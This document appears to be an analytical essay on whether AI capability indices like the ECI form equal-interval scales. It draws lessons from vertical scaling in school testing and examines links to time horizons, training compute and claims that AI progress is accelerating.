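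The critics also see a dilemma in the choice of method. If we make strict assumptions, such as a common logistic curve and equal slopes, we get real units, but they measure only success on questions that satisfy those assumptions. If we drop the common curve and require only that better models score higher, we can include almost any benchmark, but we can only rank the models, without units. The ECI falls between these options because it keeps the common curve but lets the slopes vary.

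An example from Ballou shows that two scales can both be sound even though equal gains on one are unequal on the other. A firm rotates thirty workers among thirty machines and records only the daily output of each pair. A measurement theorist finds that the data satisfy the conjoint conditions and calculates a productivity score for every worker. An engineer with a stopwatch then discovers that output is the share of the day the worker spends working, multiplied by the share of the day the machine runs properly. The engineer proposes measuring productivity by the worker's share, and the theorist's score is the logarithm of that share.

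If three workers are busy for 25%, 50% and 100% of the day, a theorist who counts doublings of output finds two equal steps, while an engineer who times how long each worker is busy finds that the second step is twice as large as the first. Both use valid interval scales, but they measure different properties, and the firm has to decide which one it cares about. *C* and exp(*C*) are related in the same way, because equal steps in *C* multiply exp(*C*) by a constant factor. However, nobody has yet found a way to measure general capability as directly as a stopwatch measures working time.

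Ballou notes that on such scales, when slopes are equal, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes the same gain in ability on a very hard question as on a very easy one. Many people may find this odd. Someone who judges ability by how long something takes to learn, or by how many other problems it helps them solve, may well disagree that the two gains are equal.

One way to avoid the dispute is to take what Ballou calls the operational view, that an ability exists only as part of a statistical model, which can be more or less useful. The ECI would then be a convenient summary of benchmark results, and asking whether its steps are truly equal would make no sense. This position is consistent, but it means that a steeper ECI trend would show only that benchmark results, as summarised by this formula, are improving faster, not that AI itself is.

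A more hopeful reply is that temperature scales once had a similar problem. Intervals that were equal on a thermometer with one liquid were unequal on a thermometer with another, and physicists could determine which intervals were equal only after they had a theory of heat. AI research may produce a similar theory of capability. AI models are in some ways easier to study than people, because researchers can rerun them from the same starting point as often as they like.

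Even without a theory, people also have some sense of how far apart levels of capability are. If we defined capability as the exponential of the ECI itself, the rise from 173 to 174 would be larger than all earlier progress, which hardly anyone would accept. But this kind of judgement can only rule out absurd scales. We can't use it to decide whether a small ECI gain near GPT-5 is the same increase in capability as an equal ECI gain near GPT-4 or almost three times as large, as it is on the exponential scale in raw units.

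## What happened when schools measured growth on such scales?

American schools have plotted pupils' growth on IRT scales since the early 1980s. A third-grader, aged eight or nine, can't sensibly take the same mathematics test as an eighth-grader, so test publishers write a test for each grade and link the tests on one scale, a practice called vertical scaling. When researchers later put the same pupils' results on different scales, some findings about growth shrank or reversed.

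### Joining the grades

*Using Learning Progressions to Design Vertical Scales that Support Coherent Inferences* (Briggs and Peck, 2015) describes the usual way to put several grades on one scale. Neighbouring grades answer some of the same questions, and the publisher assumes that each shared question is equally difficult for both. Suppose a Rasch model of the third-graders, with their average ability set to 0, gives the shared questions an average difficulty of 0.8. A separate model of the fourth-graders, again with an average of 0, gives 0.2. Under the publisher's assumption, the average fourth-grader must be 0.6 units ahead. Repeating this for each pair of neighbouring grades links the youngest pupils to the oldest. Publishers can also fit all the grades at once, as the ECI does with AI models.

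The measured growth depends on which questions the grades share. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, linked the same mathematics results for grades 3 to 7 in three ways. Growth looked much larger when the shared questions came from the upper grade of each pair than when they came from the lower grade, and a mixture gave results in between. A plausible reason is that the older pupils have just had lessons on the upper-grade material and the younger ones haven't.

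The content of mathematics also changes from grade to grade. The Common Core standards for grades 3 to 8 cover ten content areas in mathematics, but only geometry appears in every grade. Briggs and Peck therefore doubt that "twice as much growth in mathematics" means anything across those years. They would build separate scales for narrower skills, such as fractions, where research suggests the order in which pupils learn the material.

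### Do gains and differences shrink with age?

In 1981 the publisher of the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills (CTBS) switched to IRT from an older method of Thurstone's, which relies on assumptions about how ability is distributed among pupils. Ballou reprints the new scores from a 1986 paper by the psychometrician Wendy Yen and sets them beside 2005 results from the Northwest Evaluation Association (NWEA), another test maker:

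| Test and grades | First yearly gain | Last yearly gain | Standard deviation, lowest grade | Standard deviation, highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTBS computation, 1–12 | 186 | 0 | 158 | 20 |
| CTBS vocabulary, 1–12 | 91 | 5 | 85 | 55 |
| NWEA mathematics, 2–9 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 11.8 | 17.4 |
| NWEA reading, 2–9 | 14.7 | 1.9 | 16.2 | 15.3 |

If the first row is taken literally, twelfth-graders differ from each other in computation only an eighth as much as first-graders do. But on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, the differences grew with age. Psychometricians argued for years about whether the shrinkage was real or came from short tests, floor and ceiling effects, or a wrong model. Yen thought that "choosing the right scale is not an option" because there was no true scale to find. She reasoned that a child who learns the names of letters one day and their sounds another is learning different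 kinds of thing.

The slowdown in growth has been more consistent than the shrinkage in the spread of scores. NWEA draws all its questions from one large bank, so errors in linking separate tests can't explain the falling gains on its tests. Dadey and Briggs (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments*, compared 16 states and expressed each year's growth in standard deviations of pupils' scores. In reading, average growth fell from 0.55 between grades 3 and 4 to 0.29 between grades 7 and 8. In mathematics, it fell from 0.53 to 0.33. Growth trended downward in 15 states for reading and 14 for mathematics, but the spread of scores narrowed only a little in reading and hardly at all in mathematics.

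The states still differed a lot in how much growth they measured. A gain of 0.20 standard deviations from a reading programme would equal about a year and a half of growth between grades 7 and 8 in Arizona, but only a third of a year in New Mexico. Dadey and Briggs could check some features of the tests, such as the type of IRT model, but these explained little of the variation.

In two states, the average score in one grade was lower than in the grade before. The states and their contractors then adjusted the upper-grade scores until the averages followed a smooth curve. Dadey and Briggs point out that if such adjustments are allowed, a state can produce any growth pattern it wants.

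All 16 states used logistic IRT models, so their agreement can't show whether growth would also slow on another kind of scale. Ballou gave 108 staff and students in his university department two sets of seven mathematics questions, an easy set with simple sums and charts and a hard set with topics such as algebra and solid geometry. He asked who would have to learn more mathematics to answer all seven questions in their set, a pupil who could answer two of the easy ones or a pupil who could answer two of the hard ones. On the IRT scale, both need the same gain, but only 15 respondents said so. Another 47 chose the pupil with the hard questions, 13 chose the other pupil, and 33 said the answer was indeterminate. If the 47 are right, the IRT scale understates gains at the upper end, and at least part of the slowdown comes from the scale.

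### A mild bend in the scale

Ballou then tested how much a different scale would matter, using the mathematics scores of 98,760 pupils in a southern state. He looked for a transformation that would make the median pupil's gain equal in every grade. A quadratic curve with only a modest bend did this, removing the slowdown.

The same bend had a large effect on comparisons between strong and weak pupils. The table shows how much a pupil had to gain to stay at the 90th percentile, divided by the gain needed to stay at the 10th:

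| Grades | Original scale | Transformed scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.95 | 7.90 |
| 3 to 4 | 1.34 | 3.95 |
| 4 to 5 | 1.23 | 2.87 |
| 5 to 6 | 2.24 | 4.91 |
| 6 to 7 | 1.62 | 3.50 |
| 7 to 8 | 1.13 | 2.35 |

Between grades 2 and 3, the strong pupil grew slightly less than the weak pupil on the original scale but nearly eight times as much on the new scale. In the other five rows, the strong pupil grew more on both scales, but the size of the difference changed from one scale to the other.

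This matters for teachers because some school systems judge them by "value added", an estimate of how much their pupils gained compared with what earlier scores would predict. Ballou proposed an alternative that uses only the order of the scores, so no monotone transformation can change the result. It pairs each of a teacher's pupils with pupils elsewhere in the district who had similar scores the year before. If the teacher's pupils score higher in 60% of these comparisons and lower in 40%, the teacher gets 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

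He compared this measure with a conventional one for 237 fifth-grade mathematics teachers. Of the 59 teachers in the top quarter on one measure, 47 were also in the top quarter on the other. One teacher in ten moved by 45 places or more, and three moved between the top and bottom quarters. Some of this disagreement would remain even on a perfect interval scale, because the conventional measure compares averages, which a few pupils with huge gains can raise, while the new one counts how many comparisons the pupils win.

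Briggs and Domingue (2013), in *The Gains From Vertical Scaling*, find that the choice of scale affects comparisons of gains mainly when the scale makes the spread of scores shrink a lot over time. Suppose the average rises from 100 to 120 while the standard deviation falls from 20 to 15. A pupil who stays one standard deviation above average goes from 120 to 135 and gains 15 points. A pupil who stays one standard deviation below average goes from 80 to 105 and gains 25. A teacher with many strong pupils would look worse than a colleague with many weak ones, although no pupil's rank had changed. If the standard deviation had stayed at 20, both pupils would have gained 20 points.

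### The gap between Black and White pupils

Economists have asked whether the gap in test scores between Black and White American children widens during the first years of school, which might suggest that schools are part of the cause. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, examined reading scores from the start of kindergarten to third grade in two large surveys. Plausible changes of scale that kept the scores in the same order reversed the gap's growth in one survey and greatly reduced its growth in the early years in the other.

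They also calculated bounds, which are the smallest and largest results that any monotone transformation can produce. An invented example with two groups shows why such bounds can be very wide:

| | Kindergarten | Third grade |
|---|---|---|
| Group A and group B above a low score | 60% and 40% | 99% and 97% |
| Group A and group B above a high score | 2% and 1% | 60% and 35% |

The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2 on a scale that awards nearly all its points for passing the low score, but grows from 1 percentage point to 25 on a scale that awards them for passing the high score. Every other increasing scale amounts to a weighted mixture of such thresholds. If group A has the larger share above every possible threshold, it is ahead on all these scales, even when the gap shrinks on some and grows on others.

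On the real data, Bond and Lang found bounds that they call uninformative, allowing everything from a small gap that declines after kindergarten to no gap at first and a growing one later. To narrow the bounds, researchers have to rule out some transformations as unreasonable, and Ballou warns that they may be tempted to keep only those that preserve their original results.

### Tying scores to later outcomes

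Another remedy is to base the distances between scores on something with a natural unit, such as years of schooling. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each score with the average amount of education that pupils with that score eventually completed. If pupils who score 40, 50 and 60 go on to complete an average of 12, 12.5 and 14 years of schooling, the step from 50 to 60 counts three times as much as the step from 40 to 50.

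Errors in the test scores make this method understate the gap. Some pupils who scored 60 were lucky and some who scored 40 were unlucky, so the later outcomes of the two groups differ less than those of pupils whose true levels are 60 and 40. Without a correction, the gap grew rapidly in the early school years, especially in reading. After Bond and Lang corrected for measurement error, the gap was large from the start and roughly constant, and a few measures of family background explained most of it. If scores are less reliable at younger ages, measurement error may largely explain the apparent growth.

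The distances between scores also depend on which outcome is chosen. Scores may rise in a straight line with years of schooling but follow a curve with earnings. Ballou adds that every new test would need its own conversion, and that the data for it would be available only years later, if ever. Even if earnings were all that mattered, someone would have to decide whether an extra dollar counts the same for a future banker as for a future cleaner.

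### Direct tests of equal intervals

Briggs (2013), in *Treating the pathology?*, argues that anyone who measures amounts of growth on a vertical scale should first use the conditions of conjoint measurement to test whether the scale has equal intervals. His example is the Lexile reading scale. Andrew Kyngdon had concluded in 2011 that reading ability on that scale is a quantity. Trendler (2011), in *Finally the breakthrough?*, contrasted this conclusion with Michell's statement the same year that there was no evidence that any ability is a quantity.

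An existing test scale had seemed to meet the conditions under an earlier Bayesian check, but Domingue found that it failed his improved version. He then simulated applying the Rasch model to data that don't fit it. The estimates made differences among weaker pupils look smaller than they were, but the effect on comparisons of schools and teaching programmes was small. A scale can therefore fail the test for equal intervals and still be good enough for some purposes.

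### Where pupils and AI models differ

AI indices have the same basic design as vertical scales, so the school results are a reason not to read too much into a bend in an AI growth curve. Ballou removed a similar bend with a mild transformation. But AI researchers have much less data for checking their scale. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* reports that the test for equal intervals works quite consistently with 1,000 test-takers but often misses violations with 250, and the 2025 version of the ECI has fewer models than that. *Effects of vertical scaling methods on linear growth estimation* is more encouraging about small samples. It finds no gross bias in simulated growth as long as each test has at least 20 questions. The ECI has about seven scores per model, which are more precise than single answers but provide little evidence about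 whether the assumed curve has the right shape.

The models are also related to each other. A developer may release several versions trained on much the same data, and if that data suits one benchmark, all of them will do unusually well on it. Counting them as independent test-takers exaggerates how much evidence there is. Pupils who share a teacher create the same problem, but it is milder in schools because a state has thousands of classes, while only a few companies build leading AI models.

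Neighbouring school grades overlap heavily. If scores are bell-shaped and yearly growth is 0.55 standard deviations, about three in ten third-graders score above the average fourth-grader, so many questions suit both grades. The best AI models can go from 20% to 80% on a steep benchmark in about a year, so few tests are informative about leading models released two or three years apart. The choice of scale also matters more over a wide range of ability. Almost any smooth transformation of a scale is nearly straight over a short stretch, so it affects comparisons between similar models much less than comparisons of progress in 2023 and 2026.

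AI researchers have one advantage in that they can rerun an old model on a new benchmark, while nobody can go back and give a new test to the third-graders of 1981.

Rank-based methods also carry over to AI, with the same limits. Many American states report growth percentiles, which compare a pupil with others who had similar earlier scores. A pupil at the 75th percentile did better than three quarters of them, but Briggs and Peck note that this can't show whether the pupil learned more this year than last. The closest equivalent for AI is a time lag. If a model released in March matches a score that the leader first reached the previous August, it is seven months behind on any version of the scale that keeps scores in the same order. Such lags can show whether other models are catching up with the leader, but not whether the leader's own progress is accelerating.

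## Can the scores be tied to something outside the benchmarks?

A newcomer can't tell from an ECI of 150 what a model can do. Bond and Lang dealt with a similar problem in schools by converting test scores into years of education. AI researchers have tried to convert capability scores into human working time, training compute and the levels of human groups such as domain experts. These conversions can make a score easier to understand, but showing that equal steps on the scale are equal gains takes a stronger argument than a neat conversion.

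### Human working time

Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability estimate and a time horizon from METR. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of these models, chosen at random, and kept the other 40% to check it. The result, with the horizon in minutes, is

horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The R² was 0.85, so capability accounts for most of the variation in log horizons. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that shared at least five models with METR's data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so guessing the average horizon for every model would have worked better. This is odd, since both it and METR's tasks are mainly about software.

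Six benchmarks had a higher R² than the combined score, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but they shared at most 13 models with METR, about half as many as the combined score did. A high R² is much easier to get with so few points. The main advantage of the combined score may just be that it covers more models.

Here are the formula's results for five models:

| Model | Raw capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
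|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1 h 48 min | 1 h 32 min |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 1 h 48 min | 1 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 h 1 min | 2 h 17 min |

METR's estimate for GPT-4 is the one Nguyen and Fithian quote, and the last three are from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. The largest error is a factor of 1.6, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is fairly good given that the longest horizon is over 30 times the shortest, but some of these models were probably used to fit the line.

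The horizon doubles each time *C* rises by 0.188 raw units, because 3.69*C* then rises by ln 2, or 0.693. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles 2.9 times a year, or once every 4.1 months. The doubling time is about 5 months in the paper's main text but about 4 in its footnote, which uses a 7.6-fold rise per year and matches the formula. A doubling time of 5 months would require growth of only 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the paper's confidence interval.

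An error of only 0.1 units in capability, or 2.4 ECI points, changes the horizon in hours by about 45%. Ho and colleagues extrapolated to a capability of 4.4 in October 2028, which they converted to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4. That is 11 weeks of round-the-clock work or 48 weeks at 40 hours a week, so a reader who takes "17 weeks" to mean ordinary working weeks would be misled.

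### Do five points still double the horizon?

On the ECI scale, 0.188 raw units are about 4.5 points. Epoch AI uses a rounder number, saying that at the index's launch a gain of 5 points "appeared to roughly correspond" to a doubling of METR's horizon. It repeated the rule in the same words in November 2026, when the best models scored far above those the rule was based on.

GPT-6 Astra allows a rough check. Its ECI in the November release was 169, 19 points above GPT-5's. At five points per doubling, the horizon should have doubled 3.8 times, from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 32 hours. The 2025 formula, with 169 converted back to raw units, gives 57 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues puts the horizon at about a human work week. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled 4.1 times since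 GPT-5, or once every 4.6 points.

The rule has therefore held up quite well, but the comparison is rough. METR has changed its tasks since it first tested GPT-5. If GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.5 hours on the new tasks, for example, doubling the horizon would take 5.4 points. The result also depends on Astra's score, and with the 166 points it had in September, a doubling would take only 3.9 points.

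The growth rate gives a second check that doesn't depend on GPT-5's old result. Faisal reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Astra was on the index by September 2026, thirteen months after GPT-5's release, which is enough time for about 3.6 doublings. Nineteen points divided by 3.6 is 5.3 points per doubling, again close to five.

A more precise check would need more precise horizons. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is 18 ECI points under the five-point rule, or more than a year of progress. A horizon this uncertain can't show whether a model's ECI is right.

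The same problem weakened a good test of the method. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, used scores from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. The consultant read the scores off a published chart, and they predicted log horizons with an R² above 0.99. The predicted horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 40.3 hours. METR's later interval of 8.5 to 55 hours contains that prediction, but it is so wide that a prediction of 10 hours would also have fit.

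The consultant had foreseen that METR would run out of long tasks, so the post also predicted the 80% horizon. For Mythos Preview, that horizon was 5.5 hours, which was a better number to check because it was well within the range of METR's tasks.

A rough rule can be useful before METR has tested a model. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the time horizon doubles every five points, extrapolating from GPT-5 gives Fable 5.2 a horizon of 64 hours, while extrapolating from a 40-hour horizon for Astra gives 80 hours. Either would be a reasonable guess for someone deciding how long the model's test tasks should be.

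### Training compute

Capability also rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Ho and colleagues used this to estimate how fast algorithms improve, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Their formula is

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is the amount of training compute, *k* is the capability gained when ln *F* rises by 1, and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. If *k* is 0.168, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 raw units, or about 9 ECI points.

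The difficulty is that newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so a plain comparison of old and new models can't separate the two. Ho and colleagues therefore worked in two steps:

1. They estimated *k* within families of models that share the same algorithms and training data but differ in size. Any difference in capability within such a family should come from compute.
2. They used that *k* to subtract the effect of compute from the capability of each leading model. What remained was *b*, and its rise over time measured the progress in algorithms.

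On average, *k* was 0.168 and *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If capability stays constant while *b* rises by 0.297, *k* ln *F* has to fall by the same amount. The required compute therefore shrinks by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, every year.

Only three families had enough data, all of them Llama models from Meta, with four models in each. The answer depends heavily on which family we use:

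| Family | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Yearly reduction in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The full range therefore runs from 1, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50. A low *k* raises the estimate in two ways. If extra compute adds little capability, more of the observed gain must come from algorithms, so *b* rises faster. Each unit of *b* also takes a larger cut in compute to offset. Between LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, *k* falls by 40% and the estimate grows fivefold.

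Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, but they found no good reason to exclude it. They also tried several other methods:

| Method | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| Adding distilled models (trained to imitate larger ones) and the Qwen 2.5 family | about 5 times |
| Estimating *k* from all models with known compute | 2.7 times |
| Regression on compute and release date together | about 20 times |
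| Following models of similar capability that needed less and less compute | 2 to 400 times, median about 10 |

The second method probably gives too low a figure, because it counts some of the gains from better algorithms as gains from compute. The last method is very sensitive to individual models. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated naively, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, per year.

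All these methods suggest that algorithms are improving, plausibly severalfold a year, but the data don't settle whether the factor is 3 or 20. The calculation also assumes that *k* is the same for small old models and huge new ones. If new algorithms make better use of large amounts of compute, *k* rises, and the saving depends on the size of the model. Synthetic training data complicates the estimate further, because producing it takes compute that isn't counted in the final training run.

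The variation in *k* also makes compute an unreliable unit for capability. Ten times the compute adds about 11 ECI points at LLaMA 2's rate but fewer than 7 at LLaMA 3.1's.

### Human groups on the scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which later developed the version with four skills, tried a more intuitive approach in March 2026. It collected people's scores on the benchmarks and entered each group of people into the calculation as if it were another AI model.

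| Group | Raw capability | Comparable AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | – |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | above GPT-5 (2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | far above GPT-5 |

GPT-5's value differs from the 2.65 in the paper by Ho and colleagues because the lab used its own fit. The lab estimated that the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. It forecast that they would reach the level of top performers by October 2027.

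These levels rest on very few scores, between two and four for most groups. The top performers are the best player on GeoBench, the photo-location test, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90% on a mathematics test. The medallist's score covers questions of all levels, but the lab entered it for the hardest level only, which probably makes the medallist look too strong. One of the two scores for the expert committee is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, rather than a test result.

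The order of the groups also depends on which benchmarks are included. The lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense. With those included, average humans ranked above both generalists and domain experts, because average people had mainly taken tests that are easy for humans but hard for AI. Three volunteers, for example, got every question right on a test of visual physics. The formula treats a high score on a test that AI models fail as a sign of great capability. Experts had mostly taken hard science tests, which the average group was never given.

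No single scale fits both people and AI models on such tests, so removing the tests is sensible if the aim is to compare technical skills. But the orderly ranking from average human to top performer is then partly a result of that selection, so it can't be used as evidence that the scale works for people.

When the lab posted the study on LessWrong, one commenter objected that AI hadn't passed these groups in any ordinary sense, since average people, generalists and experts can all still find jobs. The commenter thought the labels obscured the real finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, and that METR's work had already made this obvious. The lab itself warns that a model with an expert-level score can't necessarily replace an expert, because real work involves ambiguity, other people and long projects, so the objection is mainly to the labels. "Scores like PhD-level experts on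 GPQA Diamond and MMLU" would be more accurate than "domain expert", though much harder to remember.

### What a straight line can prove

Suppose capability starts at GPT-4's level and rises by 0.55 raw units a year. The formulas for working time and compute then give:

| Year | *C* | Time horizon | Time added in the past year | Compute needed with unchanged algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 min | | 1 |
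| 1 | 2.15 | 29 min | 25 min | 26 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3 h 38 min | 3 h 9 min | about 700 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 27 h 36 min | 24 h | about 18,000 |

Progress is steady in both outside units if we count doublings, but it speeds up enormously if we count hours. Someone who wants to hand over whole projects might reasonably count hours, because a model that gains a day can take on far more of a project than one that gains 25 minutes. The straight line between capability and log time therefore supports treating equal intervals in the scores as equal gains only if the logarithm is the right way to measure time, and the same goes for compute.

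The simplicity of the formulas doesn't help either. If we measure capability as *c* = exp(*C*), the horizon in minutes is about 0.01 × *c*<sup>3.69</sup>, and *c* is proportional to *F*<sup>0.168</sup>. These power laws are just as simple as straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

The outside data do, however, rule out one alternative, that the log horizon is linear in exp(*C*) instead of *C*. The two forms are hard to tell apart between GPT-4 and GPT-5. For models spread evenly over that range, an R² of 0.85 would drop only to about 0.83. The two diverge for stronger models. A line in exp(*C*) that matches the formula at GPT-4 and GPT-5 would give GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about 4,400 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, but the actual horizon is about a week. So the log horizon seems to rise linearly with the ECI, even for models much stronger than those in the original fit.

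This makes some errors in the ECI less likely. METR's tasks aren't among the 38 benchmarks in the 2025 paper, so if an odd mix of benchmarks had badly stretched one part of the ECI scale, we would expect a bend in the plot of ECI against the horizon. But the line would stay straight if both scales were stretched in the same way, which could easily happen because both use logistic curves and depend mostly on tasks with answers that are easy to check. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's chart is in practice close to a chart of IRT ability, so the straight line may show mainly that two IRT scales agree.

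Their list of conditions for tying capability to an outside quantity separates whether the quantity predicts how difficult tasks are for AI from whether equal differences in it mean the same thing everywhere. A high R² can make the two hard to tell apart. METR's tasks pass the first test overall but fail the second because of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. However, this result compares log time with a logistic difficulty scale, so it can show that the two scales disagree but not which one has equal steps.

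As with the correlations between benchmarks, a high R² is easier to get when both quantities rise over time. Comparing models released close together is a harder test. In the 2025 data, o3 and Grok 4 had the same capability score, but Grok 4's horizon was 20% longer. That difference is about a quarter of a doubling, well within the error of METR's estimates.

Prediction doesn't require a capability scale with equal intervals, because we can rewrite the formula to suit any version of the scale. We can also state the speed of progress in the outside unit, for example as three doublings of the horizon a year, without claiming anything about capability in general.

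Such a claim applies only to the kinds of tasks used to measure it, which in METR's case are mainly software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success across a wide range of economically relevant work. For such work, a doubling of the horizon may be little guide to what a model can do.

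## Has AI progress accelerated, and can these curves show it?

The best ECI scores have risen faster since 2024 than before, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 across four analyses. All four come from Epoch AI or its joint paper with Google DeepMind and use largely the same scores, so their agreement mainly shows that the result doesn't depend much on how one fits the line.

### A bend in April 2024

Ho and colleagues looked only at frontier models, those with the highest score to date when they were released. They fitted two connected straight lines to the scores and estimated the breakpoint, the date when the slope changes, as April 2024. Scores grew by 0.352 raw units a year (about 8 ECI points) before that date and 0.689 (about 16 points) after it. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 reduced the speed-up from 1.95 to about 1.7 times and moved the breakpoint to mid-2024.

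Epoch AI repeated the exercise with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. It tried 5,000 possible breakpoints and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. To see how much chance could have influenced the results, it drew new sets of models at random from the data and refitted the lines each time. The middle 90% of the speed-ups ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the middle 90% of the breakpoints ranged from March 2023 to August 2024.

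In September 2026 Epoch AI instead fitted one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models.

| Analysis | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models from 2023 on | 8.4 | 16.4 | 1.95 |
| 2025 paper with older models | – | – | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, December 2021 to December 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
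| Epoch AI, non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |

Ho and colleagues think reasoning models are the likely cause of the faster growth. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the breakpoint. The timing could still fit this explanation, because two lines that have to meet can't show a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September, the best-fitting lines would bend some time earlier.

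A bent line fits better than a single straight one. In the second analysis, the bent line scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, against 48.8 and 50.4 for the straight line (lower is better). It also had the lower AIC in 90% of the random redraws and the lower BIC in about 80%. This is fairly good evidence of a bend, though probably somewhat weaker than these figures make it look. Both measures count the breakpoint as only one more parameter, but searching through 5,000 dates for it gives the bent line many chances to fit noise.

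The early scores don't look much like a straight line. In that dataset, the record rose from 104 in December 2021 (DeepMind's Gopher) to 119 in March 2022 (GPT-3.5), took a year to gain another 7 points with GPT-4, and then rose by less than a point in the eleven months before Claude 3 Opus. The "8 points a year" is an average of these three very different rates. Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110, so the first rise may have been smaller than 15 points.

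### Eight curves and four measures

Faster growth could follow shapes other than a bent line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves: a straight line, a line that may bend once, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen over time. The steepest of these, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date.

The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of the data and measured how well it predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a better test than checking how well a curve fits past scores, because a flexible curve can fit them closely and still predict badly.

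They did this for four measures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| ECI | Acceleration |
| Logarithm of METR's time horizon | Acceleration |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | Acceleration |
| Index of WeirdML results | No acceleration; one straight line fits best |

Across the first three, the pair of separate lines performed best. Reasoning models were ahead by a one-off jump and also improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI says it can't pin down a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters a great deal for forecasts, because two straight lines imply that growth will continue at its present speed, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that it will keep getting faster.

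Most of the candidates could not have shown a slowdown, because Epoch AI allowed the five curves to bend only upwards. Only the separate lines and the line with one bend could have been flatter at the end. Including curves that level off probably wouldn't have changed the result, since the record has risen from 156 in February 2026 to 174 in November, but it would have made the comparison fairer to people who expect progress to level off.

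The three measures that accelerated are not independent either. The mathematics index shares FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MATH Level 5 with the ECI. All three measures also depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers have used much more reinforcement learning since 2024. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

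WeirdML shows no detectable acceleration, even though it also tests programming. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such tight limits. If so, part of the acceleration elsewhere comes from what developers chose to train for. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

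### How often the detector is wrong

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect a future acceleration, using simulated data where they knew the true growth rate. In a typical run, 600 models appeared over ten years, each was tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and capability rose steadily until a set date, when its growth rate doubled. The method used only the benchmark scores. They counted an acceleration as detected if the line after the estimated breakpoint was steeper than the line before it by more than a chosen factor.

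With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Going from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. Oddly, the method detected a fourfold or eightfold acceleration hardly any sooner than a doubling.

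On synthetic data with no acceleration, the detection method falsely detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

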